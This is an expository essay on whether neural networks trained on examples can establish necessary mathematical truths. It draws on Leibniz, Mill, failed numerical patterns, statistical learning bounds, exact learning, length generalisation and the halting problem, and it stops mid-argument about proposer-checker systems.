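# Whether learned AI systems can establish necessary truths or only generalise from examples

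## Necessary truths, proofs and generalisation from examples

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Neural networks, including language models, are familiar examples. People now ask such systems questions about mathematics and logic. The answers are necessary truths, which are statements that could not have been false, such as 7 + 5 = 12 or the fact that no fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2. A necessary truth often covers infinitely many cases, but training data contains only finitely many examples. The question of whether a system that learned from examples can establish such a truth, or can only make a good guess at it, is partly technical and partly philosophical, and the philosophical part is about three centuries old.

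A *universal claim* is a statement about every case in some domain, for instance that every multiple of 4 is even. An *impossibility claim* says that something does not exist or cannot happen, and it can be restated as a universal claim. For example, "no fraction squared equals 2" means that every fraction, when squared, gives something other than 2. Establishing an existence claim requires much less. It takes only a *witness*, a single object that settles the claim once somebody has checked it. For example, 17 is a witness to the claim that some number between 2 and 390 divides 391, since anyone can check that 17 × 23 = 391. A counterexample is also a witness, because it shows that an exception exists and so refutes the universal claim.

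A *proof* is a finite chain of steps that starts from axioms (statements accepted at the outset) or earlier theorems, and in which every step follows by a rule that never leads from truth to falsehood. Even a short proof can cover infinitely many numbers without testing any of them. For example, every multiple of 4 is even because it has the form 4k, which equals 2 × 2k. Witnesses and proofs are both *certificates*, finite objects that a simple procedure can check and that guarantee the claims they accompany. The value of a certificate does not depend on its source. For example, 17 divides 391 whether a mathematician or a neural network suggested it.

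A claim can be necessarily true without having been established. If a universal claim about whole numbers is true, it could not have been false, even if nobody ever finds a proof. On the traditional view, examples do not provide grounds for asserting such a claim.

### Leibniz on instances

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the classic argument in the preface to *New Essays on Human Understanding* (written about 1704 and put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in 2005). He was answering John Locke, who held that everything in the mind comes from experience. Leibniz replied that the senses provide only particular cases, and that however many of these confirm a general truth, they cannot establish that it holds everywhere and must hold, because what has happened so far need not always happen in the same way.

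His example is the alternation of day and night. The Greeks, the Romans and every other people they knew of had always seen day and night follow each other within twenty-four hours. It would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, as travellers to the far north discovered. It would also have been wrong to call it a necessary truth even just for Europe, because the sun might one day cease to exist. Extending a rule to places where it is false is therefore a separate mistake from treating a true rule as a necessary one.

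Leibniz thought experience had some use in mathematics. It prompts people to notice truths they would otherwise never have thought of, and it can corroborate a proof, as a second check catches slips in a long sum. But in the body of the *New Essays*, he held that the proof itself must come from the understanding alone, and he drew from this a theory of innate ideas. His point about instances does not depend on that theory, only on the observation that a list of cases, however long, can leave out an exception.

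In the preface, Leibniz describes animals as pure "empirics". He thought that when a new situation resembles earlier ones, they expect the rest to be similar too, but cannot tell whether the same reasons are at work. He added that this makes them easy to trap.

### Patterns that held and then failed

As with sunrises, a long run of examples in arithmetic doesn't guarantee the next case. Starting from n = 0, the formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71, all of them prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves). *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* (Heffernan, Lord and MacHale, 2024) has a table of the formula's values, with a prime for every n from 0 to 39, ending with 1601. The pattern fails at n = 40, where the value is 1681, or 41 × 41, and again at n = 41, where it is 1763, or 41 × 43.

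The failure follows from simple algebra. When n is a multiple of 41, all three terms of n² + n + 41 are divisible by 41, so the total is too, and there are infinitely many such n. Most values remain prime for a while, and Heffernan and colleagues count only fourteen composites (products of smaller numbers) between n = 40 and n = 100. The number of composites slowly catches up and equals the number of primes at n = 2336, by which point the rule that held for its first forty cases has been right about half the time.

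The same formula also has a pattern that never fails. If n has the form 40 + k², where k is any whole number from 1 upwards, the value is always composite, because

(40 + k²)² + (40 + k²) + 41 = (k² − k + 41)(k² + k + 41).

Multiplying out both sides confirms this, and both factors on the right are at least 41. This one-line proof shows that a number of the form 40 + k² can never yield a prime. Forty successes in a row did not prove that the formula always yields primes.

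The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler announced the run of forty primes in *Extract of a Letter from the Elder Mr. Euler to Mr. Bernoulli*, which the Berlin Academy printed in 1774. He used the equivalent form x² − x + 41 and called the progression remarkable because its first forty terms are prime, but he made no claim about the forty-first.

A pattern can hold for far more than forty cases and still fail, as Pólya's conjecture did. The conjecture concerns the number of prime factors a whole number has, counted with repetitions, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. A number scores +1 if this count is even and −1 if it is odd, and L(x) is the total score of all the numbers from 1 to x. The first ten totals are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya suggested that L(x) might never rise above zero from x = 2 onwards.

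In 1955 W. G. Spohn and R. Sherman Lehman checked Pólya's conjecture by computer up to 802,000 and found no exception. Three years later C. B. Haselgrove proved that infinitely many exceptions exist, but Lehman (1960), in *On Liouville's Function*, pointed out that the method neither produced one nor gave an upper bound for the first. Lehman used an approximation to guess where L(x) might peak, computed isolated values nearby, and found an exception, L(906,180,359) = +1. He could not say whether a smaller one existed. Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, checked every x up to a billion and found that the smallest exception is 906,150,257.

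The failures are also rare. Tanaka's counts add up to about 305,000 in the first billion values of x, all between 906,150,257 and 906,488,079. A program that answered "not positive" every time, without calculating anything, would be right for 99.97% of those billion values, but the universal claim behind its answers would still be false. *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* reports that a later scan up to 250 billion found no further exceptions, but that at x = 351,753,358,289,465 the total is more than a million above zero.

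Mathematicians remember these cases because they went wrong. Numerical evidence still has value, since many patterns that survive a long search turn out to have proofs. But a long run of successes looks the same whether or not a proof exists.

### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, rejected the contrast on which Leibniz relied. He argued that mathematics rests on induction (inference from observed cases to unobserved ones), just as physics does. People learn that three is two and one by handling objects. Three pebbles in a group make a different impression on the senses from the same pebbles separated into a pair and a single one, and early and constant experience teaches that the first arrangement can always become the second. Mill thought the axioms of geometry are also learned from experience, and seem necessary because the evidence for them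 is so abundant. He agreed that theorems follow necessarily from axioms, but argued that the necessity lies only in that connection and that a theorem is no more certain than the axioms behind it.

This claim is much narrower than a general licence to learn mathematics from examples. Mill held that a mathematician who calculates several terms of a series and spots the rule may fill in the rest only when there is a demonstrable reason why later terms must form in the same way as earlier ones. He noted that people who extrapolated without such a reason had sometimes got false results. He argued similarly that a proof drawn on one triangle extends to all triangles because the same reasoning would work for each, not because the theorem holds for the one drawn.

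Leibniz and Mill disagree about what gives axioms their authority, but neither would have accepted forty primes as a proof about the forty-first case. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2008), replying to a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, offers a way to confine the dispute to the axioms. Even if the axioms of Euclidean geometry are only something a community has agreed on, Pythagoras's theorem still follows from them, and we can know that it follows without surveying triangles. From here on, "established" means established relative to stated axioms and rules, a sense Mill could accept.

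Stairs also points out that *mathematical induction*, despite its name, is a form of proof and involves no guessing from instances. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for the first number, and that whenever it holds up to some number, it also holds for the next. The statement therefore holds for every number. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². This is true for n = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² always gives (n + 1)².

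### Checking every case

There is one situation in which instances do amount to a proof, and that is when none are left over. Computer scientists' standard example is *satisfiability*. Take two variables, x and y, each of which may be true or false, and four clauses that must all hold together:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y).

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if none does. There are only four assignments here.

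| x | y | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | not x or not y |
| true | false | not x or y |
| false | true | x or not y |
| false | false | x or y |

Every row breaks a clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The table is a complete proof of an impossibility claim, and a reader can check it in a few seconds.

Checking only three of the four rows would not have proved the formula unsatisfiable. Without the last clause, (not x or not y), the formula can be satisfied by making x and y both true, yet the bottom three rows of the table stay the same. Someone who had tried only those three assignments could not tell the two formulas apart.

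Mill would not have called the full table induction. He thought that saying all the apostles were Jews, after checking each one, was only shorthand for facts already known. Checking every case proves that a claim is true of all of them, but it doesn't always prove that the claim is necessary, since one of the apostles could have been a Greek. The table proves both, because each row is a small calculation that could not have come out differently.

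Enumeration can also work when the list of cases looks too long to check, provided that an argument shortens it first. In the letter that mentions the forty primes, Euler reports a proof that 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, is prime. A composite number must have a prime divisor no larger than its square root, which here is a little under 46,341. Euler also knew that any prime divisor must have the form 248n + 1 or 248n + 63. He tried every prime of those forms up to 46,339, and none divided the number. These divisions prove that the number is prime only because the argument shows that no candidate is missing.

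Without such an argument, checking every assignment soon becomes impractical. Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ of them. A computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. A proof can be far shorter than the list of assignments. In the small example, the first two clauses together require x to be true whatever y is, and the last two require x to be false, which is a contradiction.

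### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer gives the output. The parameters start as random numbers. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers and measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It then uses calculus to work out which small change in each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The program measures error only on these training examples. Correct behaviour on other cases is called *generalisation*, and developers estimate it by testing the network on examples kept out of the training data.

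For a yes-or-no question, the output is usually a number between 0 and 1. A network trained on logical formulas might return 0.999 for "unsatisfiable" when given the four clauses above. The answer would be right, but nobody could check it from the number, which does not identify which clause fails on which assignment. A language model returns a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word; a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The resulting text may well be a proof, but the probabilities do not establish whether its steps follow from one another.

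### Three questions about a learned system

Discussions of this subject easily run together three questions that can have different answers for the same system.

*Are the system's answers always right?* Answering yes makes a universal claim, covering every input the system could receive. A test score covers only the inputs in the test. Statistical guarantees can extend it to a bound on how often the system errs on similar inputs, but a system that is rarely wrong can still fail on some inputs, as does the program that always answers "not positive" to Pólya's question.

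*Does the system supply a proof?* This question applies to each answer separately. A system that fails nine times out of ten can still establish a theorem on the tenth attempt if it produces a proof and a reliable checker, such as a proof assistant (software that checks proofs written as code), confirms every step. Conversely, a system could be right every time without ever offering a proof to check. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who accepts a checked proof without following it knows the theorem.

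Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula, so "for every input in this range, the output stays below 0.5" is a mathematical statement and may have a proof. If somebody proved that a network gives the correct answer on every possible input, its outputs would be as reliable as theorems, even though the network itself had proved nothing. Most properties that people try to prove are more modest, for example that no slight change to a certain photograph will change the label a network gives it. Such a proof would cover every slight change, but the label could still be wrong.

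## What success on examples can establish

If a network has answered a thousand test questions without a mistake, statisticians can use that record to put a bound on how often it errs on new questions.

### The statistical guarantee

Statistical learning theory assumes that the training examples and the inputs the system receives later are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Nobody has to know what that distribution is. A *loss* function scores each answer. For yes-or-no questions, a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, so the average loss is the probability of an error on a new random input.

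György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, give the standard result for *linear classifiers*, which multiply each of d input numbers by a weight, add up the results and answer "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. If a linear classifier produced the labels and training finds one that fits all n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained classifier's error rate is at most a constant times d log(n/δ)/n. Doubling the number of examples nearly halves this bound. The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, because inputs too rare to turn up in training are also too rare afterwards to add much to the error rate.

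Computer scientists call such results "probably approximately correct" because the guarantee is qualified in two ways. The δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, and even when the sample is representative, the bound limits only the rate of error. György and colleagues also concede that bounds of this type may have little relevance to modern neural networks, although experience suggests that more data steadily improves those networks.

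### An error-free test

Testing can bound a network's error rate without knowing how the network learned. If the true error rate is p, the chance that the network answers n independent random test cases correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, that chance is close to e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is lower for higher error rates. So n random trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. That bound is 0.3% after a thousand such trials and 0.0003% after a million. It never reaches zero, because a system with any error rate below 100% has some chance of passing every trial.

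In the case of Pólya's conjecture, the program that always answers "not positive" is wrong for about 305,000 of the whole numbers up to a billion. A test of 1,000 numbers drawn at random from that range will miss all of these exceptions 74% of the time. A test of 10,000 will miss them about 5% of the time, as the 3/n rule predicts. But if the testers draw only from the first 900 million numbers, no test of any size will find an exception, since there are none that low.

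The bound therefore applies only to the distribution from which the test examples were drawn. This seriously restricts what the test can establish about all whole numbers, because no probability distribution gives every whole number the same chance, and any distribution puts 99% of its weight below some finite limit. A program could be wrong about every number above that limit and still have an error rate under 1%. The calculation also assumes that the system was fixed before the test. If developers test a hundred systems and keep the one that happened to make no errors, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

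### Average loss and worst-case loss

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that average performance is the wrong target for deductive reasoning. They propose *exact learning*, which Dana Angluin defined in 1988 and which requires the correct answer on every possible input. They replace the average loss with the loss on the worst input. For yes-or-no questions with fixed answers, this loss is 0 if the system never errs and 1 if it errs on even one input.

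The worst-case loss is also the highest average loss that any distribution can produce, because a distribution can put all its weight on the worst input. A benchmark samples from one distribution, so good scores on several benchmarks do not imply a low worst-case loss. In an experiment on simple logic problems, György and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to write out its reasoning step by step. It scored 1.0 on problems from the generator that had supplied its training data and 0.999 on problems from a different generator. Even a perfect score on 2,048 problems, the size of their evaluation set, is compatible with an error rate of about 0.15%.

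Their Proposition 3.1 shows that reaching a low average error can take far fewer examples than identifying the exact rule. The inputs are strings of d bits. One candidate rule answers "no" to every string, and the other answers "no" to every string except the one made entirely of zeros. Until that string turns up, both rules give every example the same label. If the number of random examples is tiny compared with 2ᵈ, any *learner* (the whole training procedure, from data to finished rule) fails to identify at least one of the two rules with a probability that does not shrink as d grows. For d = 100, there are about 10³⁰ strings. A number of examples on the order of d², ignoring logarithms, is enough to bring the average error below 1/d.

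The examples come from a uniform distribution, in which every string is equally likely, so poor coverage does not explain the result. Theorem 3.2 extends the result to any distribution and any set of candidate rules. The proof starts with two rules and the probability p that they disagree on a random example.

1. The chance that all n examples miss the disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np. If n is less than 1/(2p), this chance is more than 1/2.
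2. When every example misses it, both rules produce exactly the same training data, so the learner has the same chance of returning any given answer whichever rule is the true one.
3. No single answer can be right for both rules. The learner's probabilities of failing on the two rules therefore add up to at least 1/2, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

The argument does not depend on how the learner works, so it holds for neural networks, people and any future training method that receives only random labelled examples.

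### Two rules that differ only on ties

Almost every label the learner sees in Proposition 3.1 is "no", which makes the example look artificial, so György and colleagues give another in which both labels are common. The input is a pair of whole numbers, left and right, each written with 20 bits. Under one rule, the label is "yes" when left is greater than or equal to right. Under the other, it is "yes" only when left is strictly greater. Both rules are linear classifiers and differ only in the threshold, since the first requires left minus right to be at least 0 and the second requires it to be at least 1.

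Of the 2⁴⁰ possible pairs, 2²⁰ are ties, so the rules disagree on a uniform random input with probability 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. By Theorem 3.2, every learner given fewer than 2¹⁹ (524,288) random examples fails on at least one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4. Random testing would be a weak safeguard, because a network that had learned the wrong rule would still pass a test of a million random pairs about 39% of the time.

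At this size a computer could still run a small network on all 2⁴⁰ pairs, but for two 64-bit numbers there would be 2¹²⁸.

György and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models make mistakes on easy deductive problems because of the statistical approach. The tie example supports this only in part. A system that confuses the two rules is wrong on one random pair in a million, whereas the failures they cite include elementary word problems about small sums and family relations. Such rare disagreements cannot explain such common errors. A better explanation, which they also give, is that users' questions differ from the training data, so the statistical guarantee does not apply to them.

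### Learners that treat both rules alike

Theorem 3.2 has an obvious gap because it guarantees failure on only one of the two rules, and the other may be the one that matters. For example, a learner that ignores its data and always returns "greater than or equal" is perfect whenever that is the true rule.

Theorem 3.3 applies to *symmetric* learners, for which a certain change to the training data, such as flipping every label, produces the same change in the rule they return. Swapping the two numbers in every pair and flipping every label turns data labelled by "greater than or equal" into data labelled by "strictly greater". For example, (3, 5) labelled "no" becomes (5, 3) labelled "yes", and the label of the tie (4, 4) changes from "yes" to "no". A learner that is symmetric under this change has the same probability of failing on each rule, so that probability is at least 1/4 for both.

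Ordinary fully connected networks have this symmetry if gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction described earlier) starts from suitably symmetric random parameters. Transformers do not treat all input positions alike, but György and colleagues note that a similar result applies to them. Before training, transformers treat all symbols alike, and exchanging 0 and 1 while flipping the labels also turns one comparison rule into the other. The theorem does not cover further training of a language model already trained on text, because its parameters now treat 0 and 1 differently.

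A learner needs examples to reach a general rule. Built-in preferences can reduce the number it needs, but only if they happen to favour the true rule.

### Chosen examples and questions

All these lower bounds assume that the examples arrive at random. A teacher who picks the examples can convey the rule with far fewer. If the rule is known to be one of the two comparisons, the single pair (4, 4) with its label is enough to identify it.

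György and colleagues prove a more general result about the *maximum-margin* learner, which places the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For any linear classifier on d bits, this learner can recover the rule exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. For two 20-bit numbers, the set has at most 82 examples, compared with more than half a million random ones. But the set has to suit both the rule and the learner, and György and colleagues expect the same examples to work very poorly for a multilayer network. Even with a good set, gradient descent can be slow to reach the exact rule.

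A learner can also ask questions, which in Angluin's model are of two kinds. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses an input, such as a tie, and asks for its correct label. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete rule and asks for a counterexample. If there is none, the learner knows that it has finished. But "there is no counterexample" is a universal claim, so the teacher who gives that answer must already have some way to establish it, and the learner receives the necessary truth from the teacher.

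The chosen tie similarly identifies the rule by elimination, because a prior assumption has excluded every other candidate. Without that assumption, the label of (4, 4) would fit a rule that makes an exception only for the tie at 777,777.

### Training methods that come with a proof

Researchers have also proved that particular training methods lead to an exact result. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove this for binary addition and multiplication, among other tasks. For adding two 10-bit numbers, their method needs 40 training examples, while there are 1,048,576 possible pairs.

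Adding in binary means repeating a few local operations, such as adding two bits in the same column or passing a carry to the next column. Each training example shows one of these operations at one position, not a whole sum. The trained system then runs in a loop, using each step's output as the next step's input, and finishes adding ℓ-bit numbers within 2ℓ steps.

The proof uses a known formula for the average output of a trained network with a single hidden layer, in the limit where that layer is infinitely wide. On any input, training examples that match part of the input push each output bit towards its correct value, while some of the other examples interfere. For addition, Back de Luca and colleagues show that the output stays correct as long as fewer than four examples interfere with a bit, and that at most one ever does. The average output therefore has the correct sign for every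 input. Individual networks vary around this average, so the method trains many of them from different random starting points, averages their outputs and rounds the result. The number of networks required grows with the square of the bit length.

Unlike the statistical guarantee, this one states that, with high probability, the finished system is right on *every* input of the given length. The probability is over the random starting parameters, and the guarantee assumes no distribution over inputs. But it holds only for infinitely wide networks whose training data presents each step of the algorithm separately, and longer numbers require retraining. The universal claim rests on a theorem about the training method, without which the 40 examples would establish very little.

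Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, looks for conditions inside the network under which correct training answers guarantee correct answers on new combinations of familiar parts. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. In Li's small example, the task is to compute (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110.

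Suppose the network first computes an internal value h from x₁ and x₂, and then computes its answer from h and x₃. Suppose also that h takes only two values in training, one for each value of x₁ ⊕ x₂. Then h must be the same for 10 as for 01, since both pairs give 1. So on the unseen input 100, the network gives the same answer as on 010, which it learned correctly. By the same reasoning, it gives the same answer on 110 as on 000. If h had a separate third value for 10, this argument would fail, because the network would never have been trained on that value with x₃ = 0. Both networks could have perfect training scores, so only inspecting h can tell them apart.

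Neither theorem covers ordinary training on collected data, which can cause a model to lose an exact solution. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, who started a transformer with parameters that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly. Further training on instances of that problem could make the transformer's solution inexact.

### Experiments with longer inputs

An exact rule for addition works for numbers of any length, so researchers often train a network on short inputs and test it on longer ones. They call success at this *length generalisation*. Failure shows that the network did not learn the rule, and success makes it more plausible that it did.

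Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task they tried three network sizes and nine *positional encodings* (ways of representing a symbol's position in the input), with five random starting points for each of the 27 combinations. They counted a task as solved if at least one network scored above 90% at every tested size. For most tasks they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0% and perfect accuracy scored 100%.

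Only 6 of the 16 task settings passed. The successes included deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, and finding the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and reporting what came next. The failures included binary addition and parity, which is the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The networks failed at parity even on short strings. With strings of size 8 and 65,536 training examples, they scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on the training data itself, little better than chance. One of the six successes, tracking brackets nested to any depth, depended on a single run out of 135.

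The pass mark also falls far short of exact learning. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a rescaled score of 90% means 95% correct, so a network could pass with one answer in twenty wrong. That is a reasonable standard for comparing theories of what transformers can do, which was the purpose of the study. Even the best of the seven theories matched the outcome on only 13 of the 16 settings.

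These were small networks that had to answer in a single pass. Altabaa and colleagues also tested large language models. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to size 128, though addition was among the exceptions. Networks trained for a specific task still struggle to generalise reliably to much greater lengths, even after careful tuning, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

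A much smaller system that is not a transformer has gone further. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained networks that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data recorded every symbol and move of a correct program. The researchers also gave each network as many internal dimensions as that program had internal states.

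| Task | Training examples | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

Each limit in the last column is the point where the graphics processor ran out of memory. Papazov and colleagues report that their best networks made no errors on any task.

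At each length, the test used ten random pairs of numbers, plus every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. By the same calculation as before, ten trials without an error can only rule out error rates above about 26%. The evidence is stronger than that figure suggests, because adding two 3,850-digit numbers takes on the order of 30 million steps, and a single mistaken step could make the answer wrong. A network that gets several such sums right has almost certainly learned something very close to the rule.

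The test includes repeated digits because an earlier system, the Neural GPU, failed on some inputs of this kind. Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced it about a decade ago. It was trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, and its best versions correctly added random numbers of 2,000 digits. Eric Price and colleagues then found that every trained version failed on some highly regular inputs only a few digits long. Random testing had missed these failures because numbers such as 11111111 make up a tiny fraction of all numbers of their length.

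Papazov and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed exact learning. Their networks belong to a class that can carry out any computation, and no general procedure can decide whether two members of such a class always behave alike. This does not rule out a proof about a particular network, but they relied on tests.

### From short inputs to every length

For some restricted classes of rules, agreement on short inputs guarantees agreement on all inputs. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) show in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that if two idealised one-layer transformers with no limit on input length nearly agree on every input up to a certain length N, they nearly agree on inputs of every length.

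The proof replaces a long input with a short one. For long inputs, the output of such a transformer depends mostly on the proportions of different symbols among those it attends to. For any long string, there is a string no longer than N with almost the same proportions for both transformers. The transformers agree on the short string, so they must nearly agree on the long one. The required N can be very large, because one term in its formula grows with the sixth power of the number of symbols. The theorem also assumes that the correct rule is itself a transformer of this kind, and that the two agree on *all* inputs up to length N, whereas a test normally covers only a sample.

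Checking two rules on every string up to length N proves them equivalent only if any difference between them must show up by that length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that such an N can be computed from the sizes of the rules exactly when a computer can decide whether the rules are equivalent. If N can be computed, the computer can decide equivalence by checking every string up to that length. Conversely, if a computer can decide equivalence, it can list all rules up to a given size, find the shortest string that separates each non-equivalent pair, and take the length of the longest one as N. The paper applies this result to context-free grammars, the kind of rules that describe nested brackets and most programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars are equivalent, so no computable N exists for them.

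*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) extends this negative result to transformers in general and to C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers. The necessary length grows faster than any computable function. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, which real ones have, there is a bound, but it is exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the number of examples required is also exponential in the size of the shortest program for the task, and that this is the best possible bound for the restricted programs it studies. In principle, then, a finite check can establish a universal claim about such systems, but it would be too long to carry out for all except the simplest rules.

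### Self-correction

Another method works around a program's occasional errors. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced it in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990). It applies to functions with a suitable algebraic structure. The simplest are *linear* functions, for which f(x + y) always equals f(x) + f(y).

Suppose a program P is meant to compute such a function f and errs on 1% of inputs. To find f(x) even if x is one of the bad inputs, a user picks a random number r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). If both answers are right, the difference is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). Because the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range. Each call errs with probability 1%, so the chance that at least one errs is at most 2%, whatever x is.

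For example, let f(x) be the last two digits of 7x, for x from 0 to 99, and suppose P computes f correctly except at x = 50. Asking for P(50) gives a wrong answer every time. The user can instead choose r from 0 to 99 and compute P(50 + r) − P(r), with sums and differences wrapping around at 100. With r = 23, this is P(73) − P(23) = 11 − 61, which wraps around to 50. That is correct, since 7 × 50 = 350. The method fails only when r is 0 or 50, which is 2 of the 100 possible choices.

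Repeating the calculation with fresh random numbers lowers the risk further. If the user runs it eleven times and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only if at least six of the eleven runs go wrong. The probability of that, taken over the user's random choices alone, is below 3 in 100 million. This bound holds for every input, including those on which P itself always fails, so a guarantee about the average case becomes a guarantee for each case.

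Even so, the answer does not come with a proof. A small probability of error remains after any number of random repetitions, and the user has no certificate that another person could check. The calculation also assumes that f is linear, which requires a mathematical argument, and that P is wrong on no more than 1% of inputs, which usually requires testing. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld made the testing easier by checking whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y) for random x and y. A program that nearly always passes this check agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs, but the user must still confirm that this function is f.

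Many rules lack the structure that self-correction requires. One example is the earlier case of a network that learned "strictly greater" instead of "greater than or equal". Adding the same random number to both sides of a comparison, to disguise a difficult input, leaves the correct answer unchanged as long as nothing wraps around. But a tie is still a tie after the addition, so the network gives the same wrong answer every time.

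## Why a solution can be shown by one instance and impossibility cannot

Self-correction gives a very reliable answer but no certificate. Whether a certificate can exist, and how long it must be, depends largely on the claim's logical form.

### Two logical forms

Suppose a program can test any candidate answer w to a problem, and the test always finishes. A *Σ₁ statement* ("sigma one") has the form "some w passes the test". A *Π₁ statement* ("pi one") has the form "every w passes the test". "Every w fails the test" is also Π₁, because a program that can check whether w passes can also check whether w fails. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that the letters come from an older notation in which "some" was written as a sum and "every" as a product. The 1 means the statement has only one block of unbounded "some" or "every".

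The negation of a Σ₁ statement is a Π₁ statement, and vice versa. Pólya's conjecture is Π₁, since a computer can check whether L(x) is positive for any given x. Its negation, "L(x) is positive for some x ≥ 2", is Σ₁, and the one exception Lehman found was enough to prove it.

Checking finitely many candidates cannot prove a Π₁ statement about infinitely many, even if they all pass. If there are only finitely many candidates, checking them all does settle the statement, provided there are few enough to finish.

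Some claims have neither form. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and "there are infinitely many twin primes" means that beyond every number there is another pair. A single pair doesn't prove this, and a single number doesn't refute it, because the claim that no pair lies beyond that number is itself Π₁.

### Turing's theorem on halting

A computer program may *halt* (finish) or run forever. "This program halts" is Σ₁ because the witness is a number of steps, and the test is to run the program for that many steps. "This program never halts" is Π₁. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved a result equivalent to saying that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program halts.

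The usual proof starts by supposing that such a decider exists. Somebody could then write a program Q that takes the text of any program and runs the decider to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If the decider outputs "halts", Q loops forever. If it outputs "never halts", Q stops. When Q is given its own text, either output is therefore wrong.

This also rules out a general certificate for running forever. Suppose every program that never halts had a finite certificate, no halting program had one, and a fixed procedure could check them. A computer could then decide whether any program halts by alternating between running it for one more step and checking the next possible certificate, starting with the shortest. Eventually the program would halt or a valid certificate would turn up. But Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program. Formal proofs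 are also certificates, so for any fixed axioms and rules that prove only true statements, some program runs forever but cannot be proved to do so.

A proof can still show that a particular program never stops. For example, one program starts at 1, keeps adding 2, and stops if it ever reaches an even number. It never stops, because 1 is odd, adding 2 to an odd number gives an odd number, and an odd number is not even. These three facts cover infinitely many steps. A property that holds at the start and remains true after every step, such as being odd here, is called an *invariant*.

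Many mathematical conjectures can be stated as questions about whether a program halts. A program that computes L(2), L(3), L(4) and so on, and stops at the first positive total, halts only if Pólya's conjecture is false, and we now know that it does halt. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether a program that searches for an exception halts.

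### What a better proposer changes

Kang and Kim ask whether a good enough learned system could overcome this limit. In their model, a proposer, such as a trained network, suggests candidate solutions one after another, and a checker tests each by fixed rules. The proposer can try only a limited number of candidates, and this budget may vary by problem. The system answers "yes" as soon as a candidate passes and "no" if the budget runs out. Their *Proposer Independence* proposition has four parts.

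- (a) With a budget, the system always finishes. Without one, it may run forever.
- (b) Every "yes" is correct, and the successful candidate is a witness from which a formal proof of that "yes" follows.
- (c) If no program can decide which problems have an answer, the system with a budget says "no" to infinitely many problems that do have one.
- (d) If the proposer eventually suggests every possible candidate, the system without a budget finds an answer whenever there is one, and otherwise never stops.

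To prove (c), suppose that the system gave a wrong "no" on only finitely many problems. A programmer could put those problems in a table and change the answer to "yes" for each. Every "yes" was already correct, and now every "no" would be too, so the patched system would decide a question that no program can decide.

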